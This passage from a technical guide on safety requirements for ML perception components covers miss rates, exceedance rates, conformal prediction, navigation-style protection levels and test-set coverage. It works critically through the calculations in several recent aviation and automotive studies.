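The developer can also trade one kind of error for the other inside the network, by moving its confidence threshold. These invented figures show a typical pattern:

| Confidence threshold | Per-frame miss rate | False alarms per 100,000 frames without a sign | False alarms per hour at 30 frames a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 100 | 108 |
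| 0.7 | 12% | 10 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 25% | 1 | 1 |

If the requirements allow a 10% miss rate and 20 unfiltered false alarms an hour, none of these four settings meets both limits. A threshold of 0.5 meets the miss limit, and 0.7 meets the false-alarm limit. The developer then has to improve the network, change the confirmation rule or ask the safety engineers for different limits. A test report should give both rates at the threshold the finished system will use, because quoting them at different thresholds would hide the problem.

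Common benchmark scores do not work this way. The car industry often uses the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate over a range of false-alarm rates. Gauerhof and colleagues report 29% for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels in the image, 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels, and 8% for those between 100 and 200 pixels with a clear view. Distant people look small, so the overall average understates the miss rate at roughly the range where the car has to decide whether to stop. Their curves start at 0.001 false alarms per image, which is already 108 an hour at 30 frames a second.

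Average precision, probably the most widely quoted score for object detectors, has the same weakness. To calculate it, a tester lowers the confidence threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. Suppose detector X finds 80% of signs with no false alarms but cannot find the rest at any threshold. Detector Y can find 90%, with a precision of 85% at every threshold. X scores 0.80 and Y about 0.77. If the requirement is a recall of 90%, only Y can meet it, but choosing by average precision would select X.

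The score also includes results at thresholds the system will never use, and it weights all objects equally, so a person in front of the car counts the same as one on the far pavement. It treats each image separately, so it does not reflect the clustering that made the binomial formula invalid. Developers can reasonably use the score to compare versions of a network during training, but a safety requirement based on it would not correspond to any branch of a fault tree.

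### A longer chain of requirements for lane detection

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar derivation for a car that keeps itself centred in a US highway lane. An ML component finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's sideways position, and a controller steers.

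They begin with a conventional requirement: when lane markings are visible, the detector shall output their positions to the tracker. This leaves out how accurate the positions must be and how often the detector may fail. Their template for ML components therefore adds the operating conditions, a metric with a threshold, the number of inputs over which it applies, a permitted probability of failure and a level of confidence. The main links in the resulting chain are:

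| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Car | Stay within the safe area of the road, with a failure probability below 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Do not exceed a sideways error of 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from earlier detections for no longer than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

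The car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, so the car has 0.95 metres to spare on each side when centred. Another requirement allows fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection. Together with the 0.94-second limit, this implies 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

The limits on consecutive frames are the best part of the study because they describe the hazard. One bad frame does not move the car out of its lane, but a second and a half of them might. Shahbeigi and colleagues also separate failures that tend to persist from failures certain to recur on particular inputs. They argue that developers have to remove the second kind, however improbable. If testers find a failure they can reproduce, the earlier assumptions no longer hold and the safety process has to run again. By that standard, a detector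 that always missed certain faded signs would be unacceptable even if such signs were rare enough to keep its misses within the budget.

For failures that tend to persist, the paper assumes that the error probability grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and it requires the probability of 143 failures in a row to stay below 6 in 10 billion. This gives a maximum initial error rate of 0.027, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. The paper leaves the full derivation to later work, but multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, and setting the product equal to 6 in 10 billion gives the same initial rate of 0.027. If that is the calculation, it uses probabilities greater than 1 from the 76th frame on, which is impossible, and the 0.973 needs a different justification.

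The study then lowers the accuracy requirement from 0.973 to 0.889, citing other protections in the car and the results of offline validation, but it quantifies neither. The change allows about four times as many errors (11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%), and an assessor could not trace the new figure back to the safety target. This may matter little in practice, because a network that only just meets the recall and precision limits already has an accuracy of at least 0.906, so the accuracy limit rules out no further networks. The limit on position error caps the mean squared error at 0.66 metres, but squared error is measured in square metres. A constant error of 0.8 metres gives a mean squared error of 0.64 square metres and passes, although it breaks the higher-level requirement of 0.66 metres.

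An assessor can find these problems because the study gives a reason for each link in the chain, which few published requirements do. A developer could keep the chain's limits on consecutive frames and test them directly on recorded drives, and treat the accuracy, recall and precision figures as provisional until someone redoes the arithmetic.

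## Setting error limits for components that estimate a quantity

The number an estimation component produces is nearly always at least slightly wrong, so a safety requirement has to state how large an error the system can tolerate and how often the component may exceed that limit. Developers commonly report an average error, which provides neither of these.

### Two estimators with the same average error

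Suppose two components estimate the distance to a sign, both with a mean absolute error of 2 metres. The first is always 2 metres off. The second is 1 metre off in 98% of cases and 51 metres off in the other 2%. If the system can tolerate errors of up to 5 metres, the first component never exceeds the tolerance and the second exceeds it in 2% of cases.

A component with a lower average error can even make dangerous errors more often. A third component that is off by 0.5 metres in 99% of cases and by 20.5 metres in 1% has a mean absolute error of 0.7 metres. A developer choosing by that figure would prefer it to the first component, which never makes a dangerous error.

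The exceedance rate is the share of estimates whose error is larger than a stated tolerance, here 0%, 2% and 1%. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a Turin master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes it as the main safety measure for estimation components in aircraft:

ExR(τ) = (number of samples with |error| > τ) / (number of samples)

The symbol τ stands for the tolerance. Dalla Corte treats the result as an estimate of the component's failure probability, assuming that the dataset is complete and representative, the ground truth is accurate, the relationship between inputs and correct outputs does not change over time, and an error above τ causes a failure.

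The last assumption needs the most care, because errors of 5.1 metres and 51 metres count equally towards the exceedance rate. If the larger error would do much more harm, the developer can add a second, wider tolerance with a lower permitted rate.

### From the hazard to the tolerance

The error limit should depend on how the system uses the estimate. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's system warns the crew when the estimated distance to a sign falls to 71 metres. At top speed, the aircraft travels 66 metres while the pilot reacts and brakes, so the warning comes too late if the estimate is more than 5 metres too long. Warning at 76 metres would double the error limit, but it would leave less time to find the sign, which the camera can detect from at most 85 metres.

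An estimate that is too short only makes the warning come earlier. If it is 10 metres too short, the crew hear the alert at 81 metres instead of 71, or about two-thirds of a second early. That is at worst a nuisance, so the tolerance for short estimates can be much wider.

The direction of the error makes a large difference for the second estimator. If its 51-metre errors are all overestimates and one persists through an approach, the aircraft is 20 metres from the sign when the warning sounds. The aircraft travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts, so it passes the sign before the pilot touches the brakes. If the errors are all underestimates, the estimator never causes a late warning. The absolute error is the same in both cases, so the requirement should use the signed error (the estimate minus the true distance) and set a separate tolerance and permitted rate for each direction.

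How long an error lasts also matters. If an overestimate lasts for one image, the next image corrects it a tenth of a second later, when the aircraft has moved 1.5 metres, but a single underestimate can trigger the alert immediately.

### Limits for the whole domain and for its worst parts

Dalla Corte proposes three requirements. The global one limits the exceedance rate over the whole test set, the local one limits it in the conditions where the component performs worst, and the operational one limits the tolerance τ itself, so that a developer cannot pass just by choosing a large value.

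| Worst effect of a misleading output | Global exceedance rate | Exceedance rate in each critical group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | at most 10% − ε | at most 15% |
| Major | at most 5% − ε | at most 7.5% |

Dalla Corte also suggests global limits of 3% for hazardous failures and 1% for catastrophic ones, again less ε, but notes that EASA's guidance does not yet allow ML components in those roles. ε is a margin for the generalisation gap, chosen so that the gap has at most a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding it. With 10,000 independent samples, one standard formula gives an ε of about 2.2 percentage points, so a component with a 5% limit must have a measured error of 2.8% or less.

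For the local requirement, the developer divides the operating conditions into groups before choosing a model. A group is critical if its exceedance rate is at or above the 80th percentile of all the groups. In an illustrative example with six groups, the rate is 0.3% in daylight with visibility above 5 kilometres and 4.8% at night with visibility below 1 kilometre. The overall rate is about 0.8%, so a developer who checked only the global figure would miss that the rate in the worst group is six times as high. If a critical group fails the requirement, the developer must exclude those conditions from the ODD or go back to training.

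The local limit has no margin ε, which is a weakness because the critical groups tend to be small. The night-time group in the example has 96 samples, so a rate of 4.8% means about five exceedances. A component with a true rate of 7.5% would produce five or fewer more than a quarter of the time. Dalla Corte omits the margin because adding samples to rare groups would make the dataset less representative. But a developer could test each rare group on a larger, separate sample and still weight the groups by their real frequency when calculating the global rate.

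The percentages are also a matter of judgement. Dalla Corte calls them ambitious but achievable and, unlike Pai with the sign detector, does not derive them from a safety target. For a major failure, the thesis allows a hardware failure probability of one in 100,000 per flight hour, while the 5% limit applies to each output. A component that produces five outputs a second and exceeds its tolerance in 5% of them will exceed it 900 times an hour.

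Those two figures are compatible only if harm requires several exceedances in a row. If the errors were independent, eight in a row would occur less than once in a million hours. Dalla Corte sketches this kind of conversion but leaves it to future work, because independence is a strong assumption.

The developer should take the tolerance for the operational requirement from regulations if any apply, and otherwise from an equivalent conventional system. If neither exists, the developer proposes a value and agrees it with the regulator. One suggested method is to divide the largest deviation the system can withstand by the factor by which later stages amplify the error. Another is to use a multiple of the unavoidable noise in the data. This is less convincing because noise limits how accurate a model can be but does not affect how accurate it needs to be.

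### The runway-alignment example

Dalla Corte applies the requirements to a hypothetical system that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway in daylight and good visibility. Sensors record the helicopter's position, speed, height and direction five times a second. A neural network uses the last 12 seconds of records (60 samples) to predict how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next 10 seconds. The display then shows a correction towards the runway's centreline.

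A misleading prediction counts as a major failure, so the limits are 5% − ε globally and 7.5% in each critical group. The tolerance comes from a satellite-navigation requirement of 0.3 nautical miles for the approach. Because latitude and longitude can be wrong at the same time, Dalla Corte divides this by √2 and rounds down to 0.2 nautical miles (370 metres). This equals 0.0033 degrees of latitude, or 0.0047 degrees of longitude at 45 degrees north. The smaller value applies to both outputs.

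This follows the thesis's rule of using an existing regulation first, but the resulting tolerance is too wide for the task. At the maximum approach speed of 160 knots, the helicopter covers 0.44 nautical miles in 10 seconds. A network that always predicted 70% of the true movement would be wrong by 0.13 nautical miles, or about 250 metres. At 45 degrees north, this error would always stay within the tolerance in both directions, giving an exceedance rate of 0%. A tolerance derived from the hazard would start from how far a pilot following the display could stray from the centreline and still recover.

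The example also shows why errors cluster. If the network makes a prediction for every new sample, consecutive predictions share 59 of their 60 inputs, so an error in one will usually recur in the next.

### Requirements on stated uncertainty

Some components also output an uncertainty for each estimate, for example as a standard deviation or a prediction interval (a range meant to contain the true value with a given probability). Later stages can then treat uncertain estimates more cautiously. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes monitors that discard estimates whose uncertainty is too high.

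Stated uncertainty needs its own requirements. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. For example, 95% intervals should contain the true value in 95% of cases, a share known as the interval's coverage. The second is a limit on width, because an interval from 0 to 200 metres would nearly always contain the distance to the sign but be useless.

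*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to find the four corners of a runway in an image and to give a standard deviation for each coordinate. On 1,261 validation images, the mean error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20%.

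If the errors follow a normal distribution and their true standard deviation is 20% larger than stated, a 95% interval is only slightly affected and still covers about 90% of cases. But an interval that should miss the true value only once in 100,000 cases will miss it about 23 times as often as that. Good calibration at 95% is therefore weak evidence about the rare errors that matter most for safety.

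The shape of the error distribution matters for the same reason. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026) added uncertainty estimates to networks that locate points in images. On everyday photographs of people, large errors were more common than a normal distribution predicts. Switching to a distribution with heavier tails cut one network's coverage error score from 0.060 to 0.002.

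On aircraft landing images, the normal distribution fitted well, but the calibration was worse after the system converted the image points into a position. The conversion uses a straight-line approximation that becomes inaccurate far from the runway, and it treats the camera's settings as exactly known. A requirement should therefore apply to the quantity the aircraft uses, here the position.

Klushyn and colleagues calibrated the network's stated uncertainty on familiar conditions, and it reflected the errors found in those conditions. In fog at Charlotte airport, which differed from the training data, the network failed in several frames, and the stated uncertainty did not consistently indicate these failures.

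### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into intervals with guaranteed average coverage, without assuming any particular error distribution. It works with any trained model:

1. Collect n labelled examples that played no part in training (the calibration set).
2. Calculate the model's absolute error on each and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the coverage, 1 − α, and calculate the rank k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
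4. Take the k-th smallest error, q, and report each new estimate as an interval from q below it to q above it.

Suppose a distance estimator makes these nine errors on its calibration set, in metres: 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8, 4.5 and 12. For 80% coverage, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 4.5 metres. A new estimate of 80 metres becomes an interval from 75.5 to 84.5 metres. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the interval widens to 68 to 92 metres. For 95%, k is 10, but there are only nine errors, so the interval is infinitely wide.

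The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the true distance. Twelve images of one sign are not exchangeable with an image of a different sign, so a developer should calibrate on separate encounters.

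The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. With nine errors, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 errors, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points.

The coverage guarantee is also an average over conditions. Suppose intervals calibrated for 90% coverage contain the true value in 97% of cases in clear weather and 27% in fog, and a tenth of cases are foggy. Overall coverage is 90%, although most of the intervals in fog miss the true value. At an airport where a quarter of cases are foggy, overall coverage drops to about 80%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration data. A developer can calibrate separately for fog, but this requires enough foggy examples and a reliable way to recognise fog in use.

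Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the method to boxes around runways. The box must contain the whole runway because the next stage looks for the corners only inside it. They calculated a margin for each of the four sides and divided the permitted error α equally among them, so that the sides together would meet the target. This division tends to make the boxes larger than necessary. With a target of 70%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases, and the margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side.

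The correction raised average precision, counting only boxes that contained the whole runway, from about 1% to between 53% and 57%. But the corrected boxes still cut off part of the runway in roughly one case out of four, which is far from a safety target. To give a finite interval at an error probability of one in 100,000, even a single-number estimate would need at least 99,999 calibration errors.

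### Alert limits and protection levels

Satellite navigation has long had the same difficulty, because an aircraft cannot measure its own position error in flight. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines the alert limit as the largest error the operation can tolerate, and the time-to-alert as the longest permitted delay between exceeding that limit and warning the user. It defines the integrity risk as the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit while the system still presents the position as usable and gives no warning within the time-to-alert.

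The system therefore calculates a protection level, an upper bound on the current error that should hold with a very high stated probability even if one of the measurements is faulty. It may use the position only while the protection level is below the alert limit. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) applies this rule separately to horizontal and vertical position. With an invented alert limit of 40 metres, the possible outcomes are:

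| True error | Protection level | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 25 m | The aircraft uses a good position |
| 30 m | 25 m | The bound is wrong, but the error is tolerable |
| 45 m | 25 m | The aircraft uses a dangerous position without warning |
| 45 m | 50 m | The system withdraws a dangerous position |
| 10 m | 50 m | The system withdraws a good position |

Only the third outcome counts towards the integrity risk. An exceedance rate would also count the fourth, although the system handled it correctly. The fifth reduces availability, the share of time the system is usable. Availability needs its own limit because a system that withdrew every position would have no integrity risk.

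Yan and colleagues caution that an interval with good coverage is not automatically a protection level. One error in 20 can fall outside a 95% interval, and the calculation may leave out faults, links between successive errors and the time it takes to warn the user. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (2026), which considers positioning in road tunnels, recommends calling such a figure a candidate bound until tests have established its coverage and integrity risk.

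### Protection levels for camera-based landing

Satellite receivers check their measurements against each other by using more satellites than they need. Valentin and colleagues adapted this check to runway corners. Each corner provides two measurements, its horizontal and vertical place in the image, so four corners provide eight. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two measurements to spare. The software finds the position and orientation that fit the corners best, calculates where the corners should appear, and rejects the result if the measured and calculated places differ by more than the stated uncertainty allows.

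In one image, the network put the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The researchers introduced the same error into all the validation images, and the check clearly separated the altered results from the normal ones. They acknowledge that it cannot detect a fault that shifts all the corners together to match another possible position. They also prefer to overstate uncertainty slightly rather than understate it, although they say overstating it makes the check less sensitive.

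Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, took the next step and calculated protection levels:

protection level = g × λ + k × σ

The first term covers a corner that is badly wrong. In this term, λ is the largest inconsistency that the check could still miss with the permitted probability, and g is the largest position error that a fault can cause per unit of inconsistency. The second term covers ordinary noise, where σ is the standard deviation of the position error and k is about 4.6 for the chosen integrity risk of one in 100,000.

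One simulation used a runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise. At 2 kilometres, the protection level was more than 700 metres along the approach and between 24 and 52 metres sideways and vertically. A sideways bound of 25 metres or more is too large to confirm that an aircraft is over the runway. When another instrument supplied the aircraft's orientation, the levels at the same distance fell to less than 140 metres along the approach, about 2.5 metres sideways and about 6 metres vertically.

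Increasing the number of reference points from four to 20 also reduced the protection level along the approach, from more than 400 metres to about 32 metres at 1 kilometre. Protection levels are proportional to the pixel noise, so if a network's noise estimate is a fifth too low, its protection levels are also a fifth too low.

Bruvik and colleagues did not compare these levels with an alert limit or test them on real images. They also had to assume how often a corner is badly wrong, because neural networks have no equivalent of the long fault records kept for satellites. They chose one in 10,000, independently for each corner.

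The result depends heavily on that choice. With four corners, the check can handle only one fault at a time, so the probability of two or more faults must stay within the integrity risk of one in 100,000. Once each corner's fault rate passes about 1.3 in 1,000, that probability is too high and the method gives no valid protection level. The assumption that corners fail independently is just as doubtful, since fog or glare can spoil several at once.

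## Defining the operating conditions and building the test set

A measured miss rate or exceedance rate applies only to conditions like those in the test set, so developers need to define the operational design domain (ODD) in enough detail to know which images to collect.

### From a list of conditions to a grid of cells

The work starts with a list of everything that could change the component's performance. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues sort these parameters into environmental ones, operational ones and the health of the system itself. For the sign detector, the environmental parameters are weather and light, the operational ones are the aircraft's speed and the camera's position relative to the sign, and system health covers faults such as a dirty lens. Pai wants the list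 to include abnormal inputs too, because aviation already treats the requirements for ordinary software as incomplete if the software fails on such inputs.

Each parameter needs a range. The distance range, for example, has to include 66 to 85 metres, where Pai's component takes its twelve images. The parameters also depend on each other, as a car's tightest possible turn depends on its speed. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out that many ranges are obvious, but that experts can hardly specify the relations in advance when weather is involved, so ODDs written by experts are often incomplete. Their method builds the ODD from recordings instead. It puts a bell-shaped region around each recorded condition and counts a new condition as inside the ODD if it is close enough to the recorded ones.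 This captures relations that experts missed, but only among the recorded parameters.

Dependencies also show which combinations are impossible. Snow does not fall on a hot day. In Kaakai and colleagues' example of an aircraft taking off, zero airspeed at 15,000 feet cannot occur because no runway is that high. The developer should write down why each combination was removed, since nobody will test it.

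The developer then divides continuous ranges into bands, and each remaining combination of bands and categories forms a cell. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) recommends dividing until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a cell. For example, a single "fog" band is too coarse if the network finds signs easily in light mist but rarely in thick fog.

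How much data a cell needs depends on the limit it has to meet and the confidence bound the developer wants. One image is never enough, and even ten can be too few, because a network that misses 20% of the images in a cell still has an 11% chance of a perfect score on ten independent ones.

Some cells may never get enough data. Kaakai and colleagues describe a component that has to work for take-offs at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level upwards, but there is too little data from below sea level to train a model. They restrict the model to altitudes above sea level and leave the rest to other parts of the system, which have to detect when the aircraft is outside the model's range.

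After collecting the images, the developer tags each one with its conditions, labels the signs and counts the images for each condition to find gaps. The dataset for the runway sign classifier by Dmitriev and colleagues has 552 tagged images for 1,296 combinations of conditions, so at least 744 combinations have no images. Only 48 images are tagged as showing snow, and the tags for fair weather, rain, fog and snow add up to 480, which suggests that 72 images have no weather tag.

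### Representativeness and completeness

A test set is representative if conditions appear in it in the same proportions as in use. It is complete if it includes every relevant combination of conditions. EASA asks for both in its 2024 guidance, and people often confuse them because both can be described as "good coverage". The invented example below has two test sets of 1,200 independent images, all containing a sign.

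| Condition | Share in use | True miss rate | Images in representative set | Images in balanced set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear, day | 60% | 2% | 720 | 200 |
| Clear, night | 20% | 8% | 240 | 200 |
| Rain, day | 10% | 6% | 120 | 200 |
| Rain, night | 6% | 20% | 72 | 200 |
| Fog, day | 3% | 30% | 36 | 200 |
| Fog, night | 1% | 60% | 12 | 200 |
| **Expected overall miss rate** | | | **6.1%** | **21%** |

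The representative set gives the correct overall miss rate, 6.1%, which is within a 10% limit. But it has only 12 images of foggy nights, so the miss rate measured in those conditions has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The balanced set reduces this error to 3.5 points, but its unweighted average of 21% can't be used as the overall miss rate because it gives foggy nights as much weight as clear days, which are more common.

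The developer can correct the average by weighting each cell by its expected frequency:

overall miss rate = Σ (share of the cell in use × miss rate measured in the cell)

This brings the balanced set's result back to 6.1%, with a standard error of 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.69 for the representative set. The balanced set is the better choice here, as long as the assumed shares are right. If fog is twice as common as assumed and clear days are correspondingly rarer, the true figure is 7.5%, not 6.1%.

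Wiesbrock makes the same point with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the correct figure is 90.7%, which both testers would have found by reweighting their results to that ratio.

Reweighting cannot make up for a cell with no test images. If the test set had no foggy nights, the other five cells would contribute 5.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate and the missing one anything from 0 to 1, so the developer could only say that the rate is between 5.5% and 6.5%. That may be precise enough for the overall limit, but the miss rate on foggy nights would still be unknown. Reweighting also cannot correct a cell whose images don't represent the full range of conditions it covers. For example, two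 hundred images from one foggy night at one airport mostly measure how the network performs on that night.

### How quickly the cells multiply

Six cells are manageable, but the number of cells is the product of the number of values for each parameter. The sign classifier has six parameters with three or four values each, which gives the 1,296 combinations. Three more parameters with four values each, perhaps lens dirt, the age of the sign and the wetness of the surface, would raise this to 82,944. At 200 images per cell, the developer would need 16.6 million images.

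Software testers often handle this with pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values to appear together at least once. The sign classifier has 166 such pairs, and 25 well-chosen images can cover them all, but at least 1,271 of the 1,296 combinations then have no images. The set could include fog at dusk and fog at long range without including a distant sign in fog at dusk. This may be acceptable for ordinary software, where faults often depend on one or two settings, but a network that handles any two of these conditions can still fail when all three occur together.

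Pairwise coverage also depends on the list of parameters. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, examined a network that marks railway tracks in images. Their test set covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy and did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the mean IoU fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. They also note that one image is enough to cover a pair, so a high score does not mean the data are balanced.

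### The German Aerospace Center's coverage methods

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published separate methods for completeness and representativeness in 2026. Both use 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations of collision-avoidance systems, in which neural networks advise an aircraft how to avoid another. The simulations were not designed to cover an ODD, so poor results were to be expected.

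To check whether the data are complete, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, first merge related parameters where possible. They then work out the dependencies between parameters, remove irrelevant combinations, divide the ranges into bins and list the cells with no data. Their example is a system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its five inputs are the height difference between two aircraft, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice.

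| Step | Cells |
| --- | --- |
| All combinations of the five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| With the other aircraft's vertical speed fixed and the previous advice left out | 192,000 |
| Without encounters that cannot lead to a conflict or in which the aircraft are moving apart | 76,416 |
| Cells containing data | 2,001 (2.6%) |

Under one rule, the researchers exclude height differences above 633 feet at ten seconds before the closest approach, because no advice from the network could cause a near collision in the time left. The other aircraft flies level, and the system's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, so it can close a gap of at most 533 feet in ten seconds. The limit adds the 100 feet that counts as a near collision.

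The other reductions are weaker. The researchers treat aircraft that are moving apart vertically as non-critical, but a faulty network could tell a safely descending aircraft to climb back towards the other. The previous advice is also an input to the network, so the network could answer correctly after one piece of advice and wrongly after another. A developer who filled all 76,416 cells would still have tested only a small part of the network's inputs.

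The most practical result is the list of empty cells, which a developer can use to design new simulations. Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered if it contains at least one data point. They acknowledge that this shows only that someone tested the region, not whether the network behaves correctly there.

The companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), checks representativeness by comparing each parameter's distribution in the data with a target distribution. Developers should base the target on real-world data if they can, or otherwise on representative simulations, then physical reasoning, with expert judgement as the last resort. The study uses expert judgement because its purpose is to demonstrate the method.

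The obvious way to compare the two distributions is the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance names as an option. It adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Because χ² grows with the size of the dataset, a large dataset can fail the test over a small mismatch. Suppose half of all taxiing happens in daylight and 51% of the test images show daylight. With 1,000 images, χ² is 0.4, below the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the data pass. With a million images in the same proportions, χ² is 400 and the data fail. In the DLR study, even the time to closest approach failed, although its distribution was almost exactly the intended one. The test also assumes that rows of data are independent, but consecutive rows from one simulated flight are not.

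The researchers therefore use two measures of how large the mismatch is. Cramér's V removes the effect of sample size by taking the square root of χ²/n, where n is the number of samples. It is 0.02 in both daylight examples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the target share P with the share in the data Q in each bin:

KL = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. The study suggests treating a KL divergence of 0.5 or a V of 0.4 as a failure, but stresses that these thresholds are engineering guidelines with no regulatory force. The balanced test set in the weather example would fail on both measures, as expected for a deliberately unrepresentative set, with values of 0.61 and 1.9.

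Data can fill most of the bins and still match the target poorly. For the height difference between the aircraft, the data reached about 90% of the bins but lay mostly within 500 feet of zero, while the target spread out to 2,800 feet. The data clearly failed to match the target, with a KL divergence of 1.04. The mismatch is partly due to the choice of target, because real encounters also tend to involve small height differences. The empty bins also inflate the divergence, by an amount that depends on the tiny probability the researchers assign to them.

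Cramér's V for the height difference was 0.17, which the study rates as good, but that rating is doubtful because the reported values of V appear to be about ten times too small. For small mismatches, V² is roughly twice the KL divergence. The distance to the other aircraft has a KL divergence of 0.024, so its V should be about 0.22, but the study reports 0.021. Dividing χ² by both n and the number of bins minus one would explain the difference, since with 100 bins the extra division makes V smaller by a factor of √99, or about 10. Corrected for this, V for the height difference would be about 1.7, and the parameter would fail on both measures.

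Stefani and colleagues check representativeness before completeness because they argue that data added to repair the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. It seems more likely that data added for completeness would invalidate an earlier representativeness check. Filling rare cells changes the proportions, whereas adding data cannot leave a cell empty if it already has some. A developer can avoid the conflict by keeping two test sets or by reweighting.

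### Operating conditions as a probability distribution

The DLR comparison covers one parameter at a time, so a dataset could have the right shares of rain and darkness and still contain no rainy nights. Reweighting requires the frequency of each combination of parameters, and there are 82,944 combinations, too many to fill in by hand.

Wiesbrock's September 2026 report proposes a way to calculate the joint distribution of operating conditions, using automatic trains as the example. The tester first states how often each value occurs overall, such as the share of the year in which it rains, which is fairly easy to find. The tester then describes how the conditions depend on each other, using simple rules or curves. For example, it does not snow in warm weather, and temperature rises towards midday and then falls. An algorithm calculates a distribution that keeps the overall frequencies and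 follows the rules as closely as possible. The tester can add noise where a dependency is only approximate.

The result is a probability for every cell, which a tester can use to draw new test cases, reweight old results or check whether the training data are balanced. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough models of this kind gave better test statistics than combinatorial selection, which picks combinations regardless of how common they are.

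The distribution also helps set limits for particular groups. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may miss at most one person in 100 million. Its detector misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally common, the average miss rate is about at the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit must apply to each group separately.

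The calculated frequencies are only as accurate as the rules. If it rains 20% of the time and is dark 30% of the time, it could be both rainy and dark anywhere from 0% to 20% of the time. If rain and darkness were independent, the figure would be 6%. The algorithm outputs a single value for each combination, and the report does not compare these values with measured frequencies. A developer should look up the actual frequency of any combination in which the network performs poorly. Airport weather records, for instance, give rain, visibility and time of day together.

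### How test data can mislead

A test set with the right images in every cell can still produce a wrong estimate of performance. The easiest mistake is data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training. If a developer has twelve images of each sign and randomly sets aside 20% of the images for testing, almost every test image will have near-copies in the training set. The network can then score well by memorizing particular signs.

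To prevent this, the developer should split the data by recording, or better still by airport, so that the network has never seen the test signs. Comparing the resulting score with that from a random split shows how much leakage inflated the latter. Dmitriev and colleagues keep the datasets for their two networks in separate repositories. This prevents leakage between the datasets but does not separate similar images within each one. One of their networks reached an average precision of 100% on its test set. Large, simulated signs at 10 to 16 metres may be easy to detect, but a perfect score is still a good reason to check the test set for near-copies of training images.

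Label errors matter more as the permitted failure rate gets smaller. Pai's component is allowed to fail to confirm 2 signs in 10,000. If the labels are wrong in 0.5% of encounters, even a perfect component could appear to fail 50 times in 10,000, so the test could not show that it meets the requirement. Reviewing every disagreement between the component and the labels would remove most of these false failures.

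That review cannot find signs that both the labeller and the network overlooked. Suppose labellers overlook 10 faded signs in 10,000 and the network misses 8 of them. The test counts none of those 8 misses, although they are four times the limit. A second labeller helps, but may have trouble with the same faded signs. A surveyed map of the airport's signs is a better check because, together with the aircraft's recorded position, it shows when a sign should be in view, even if the sign is hard to see in the image.

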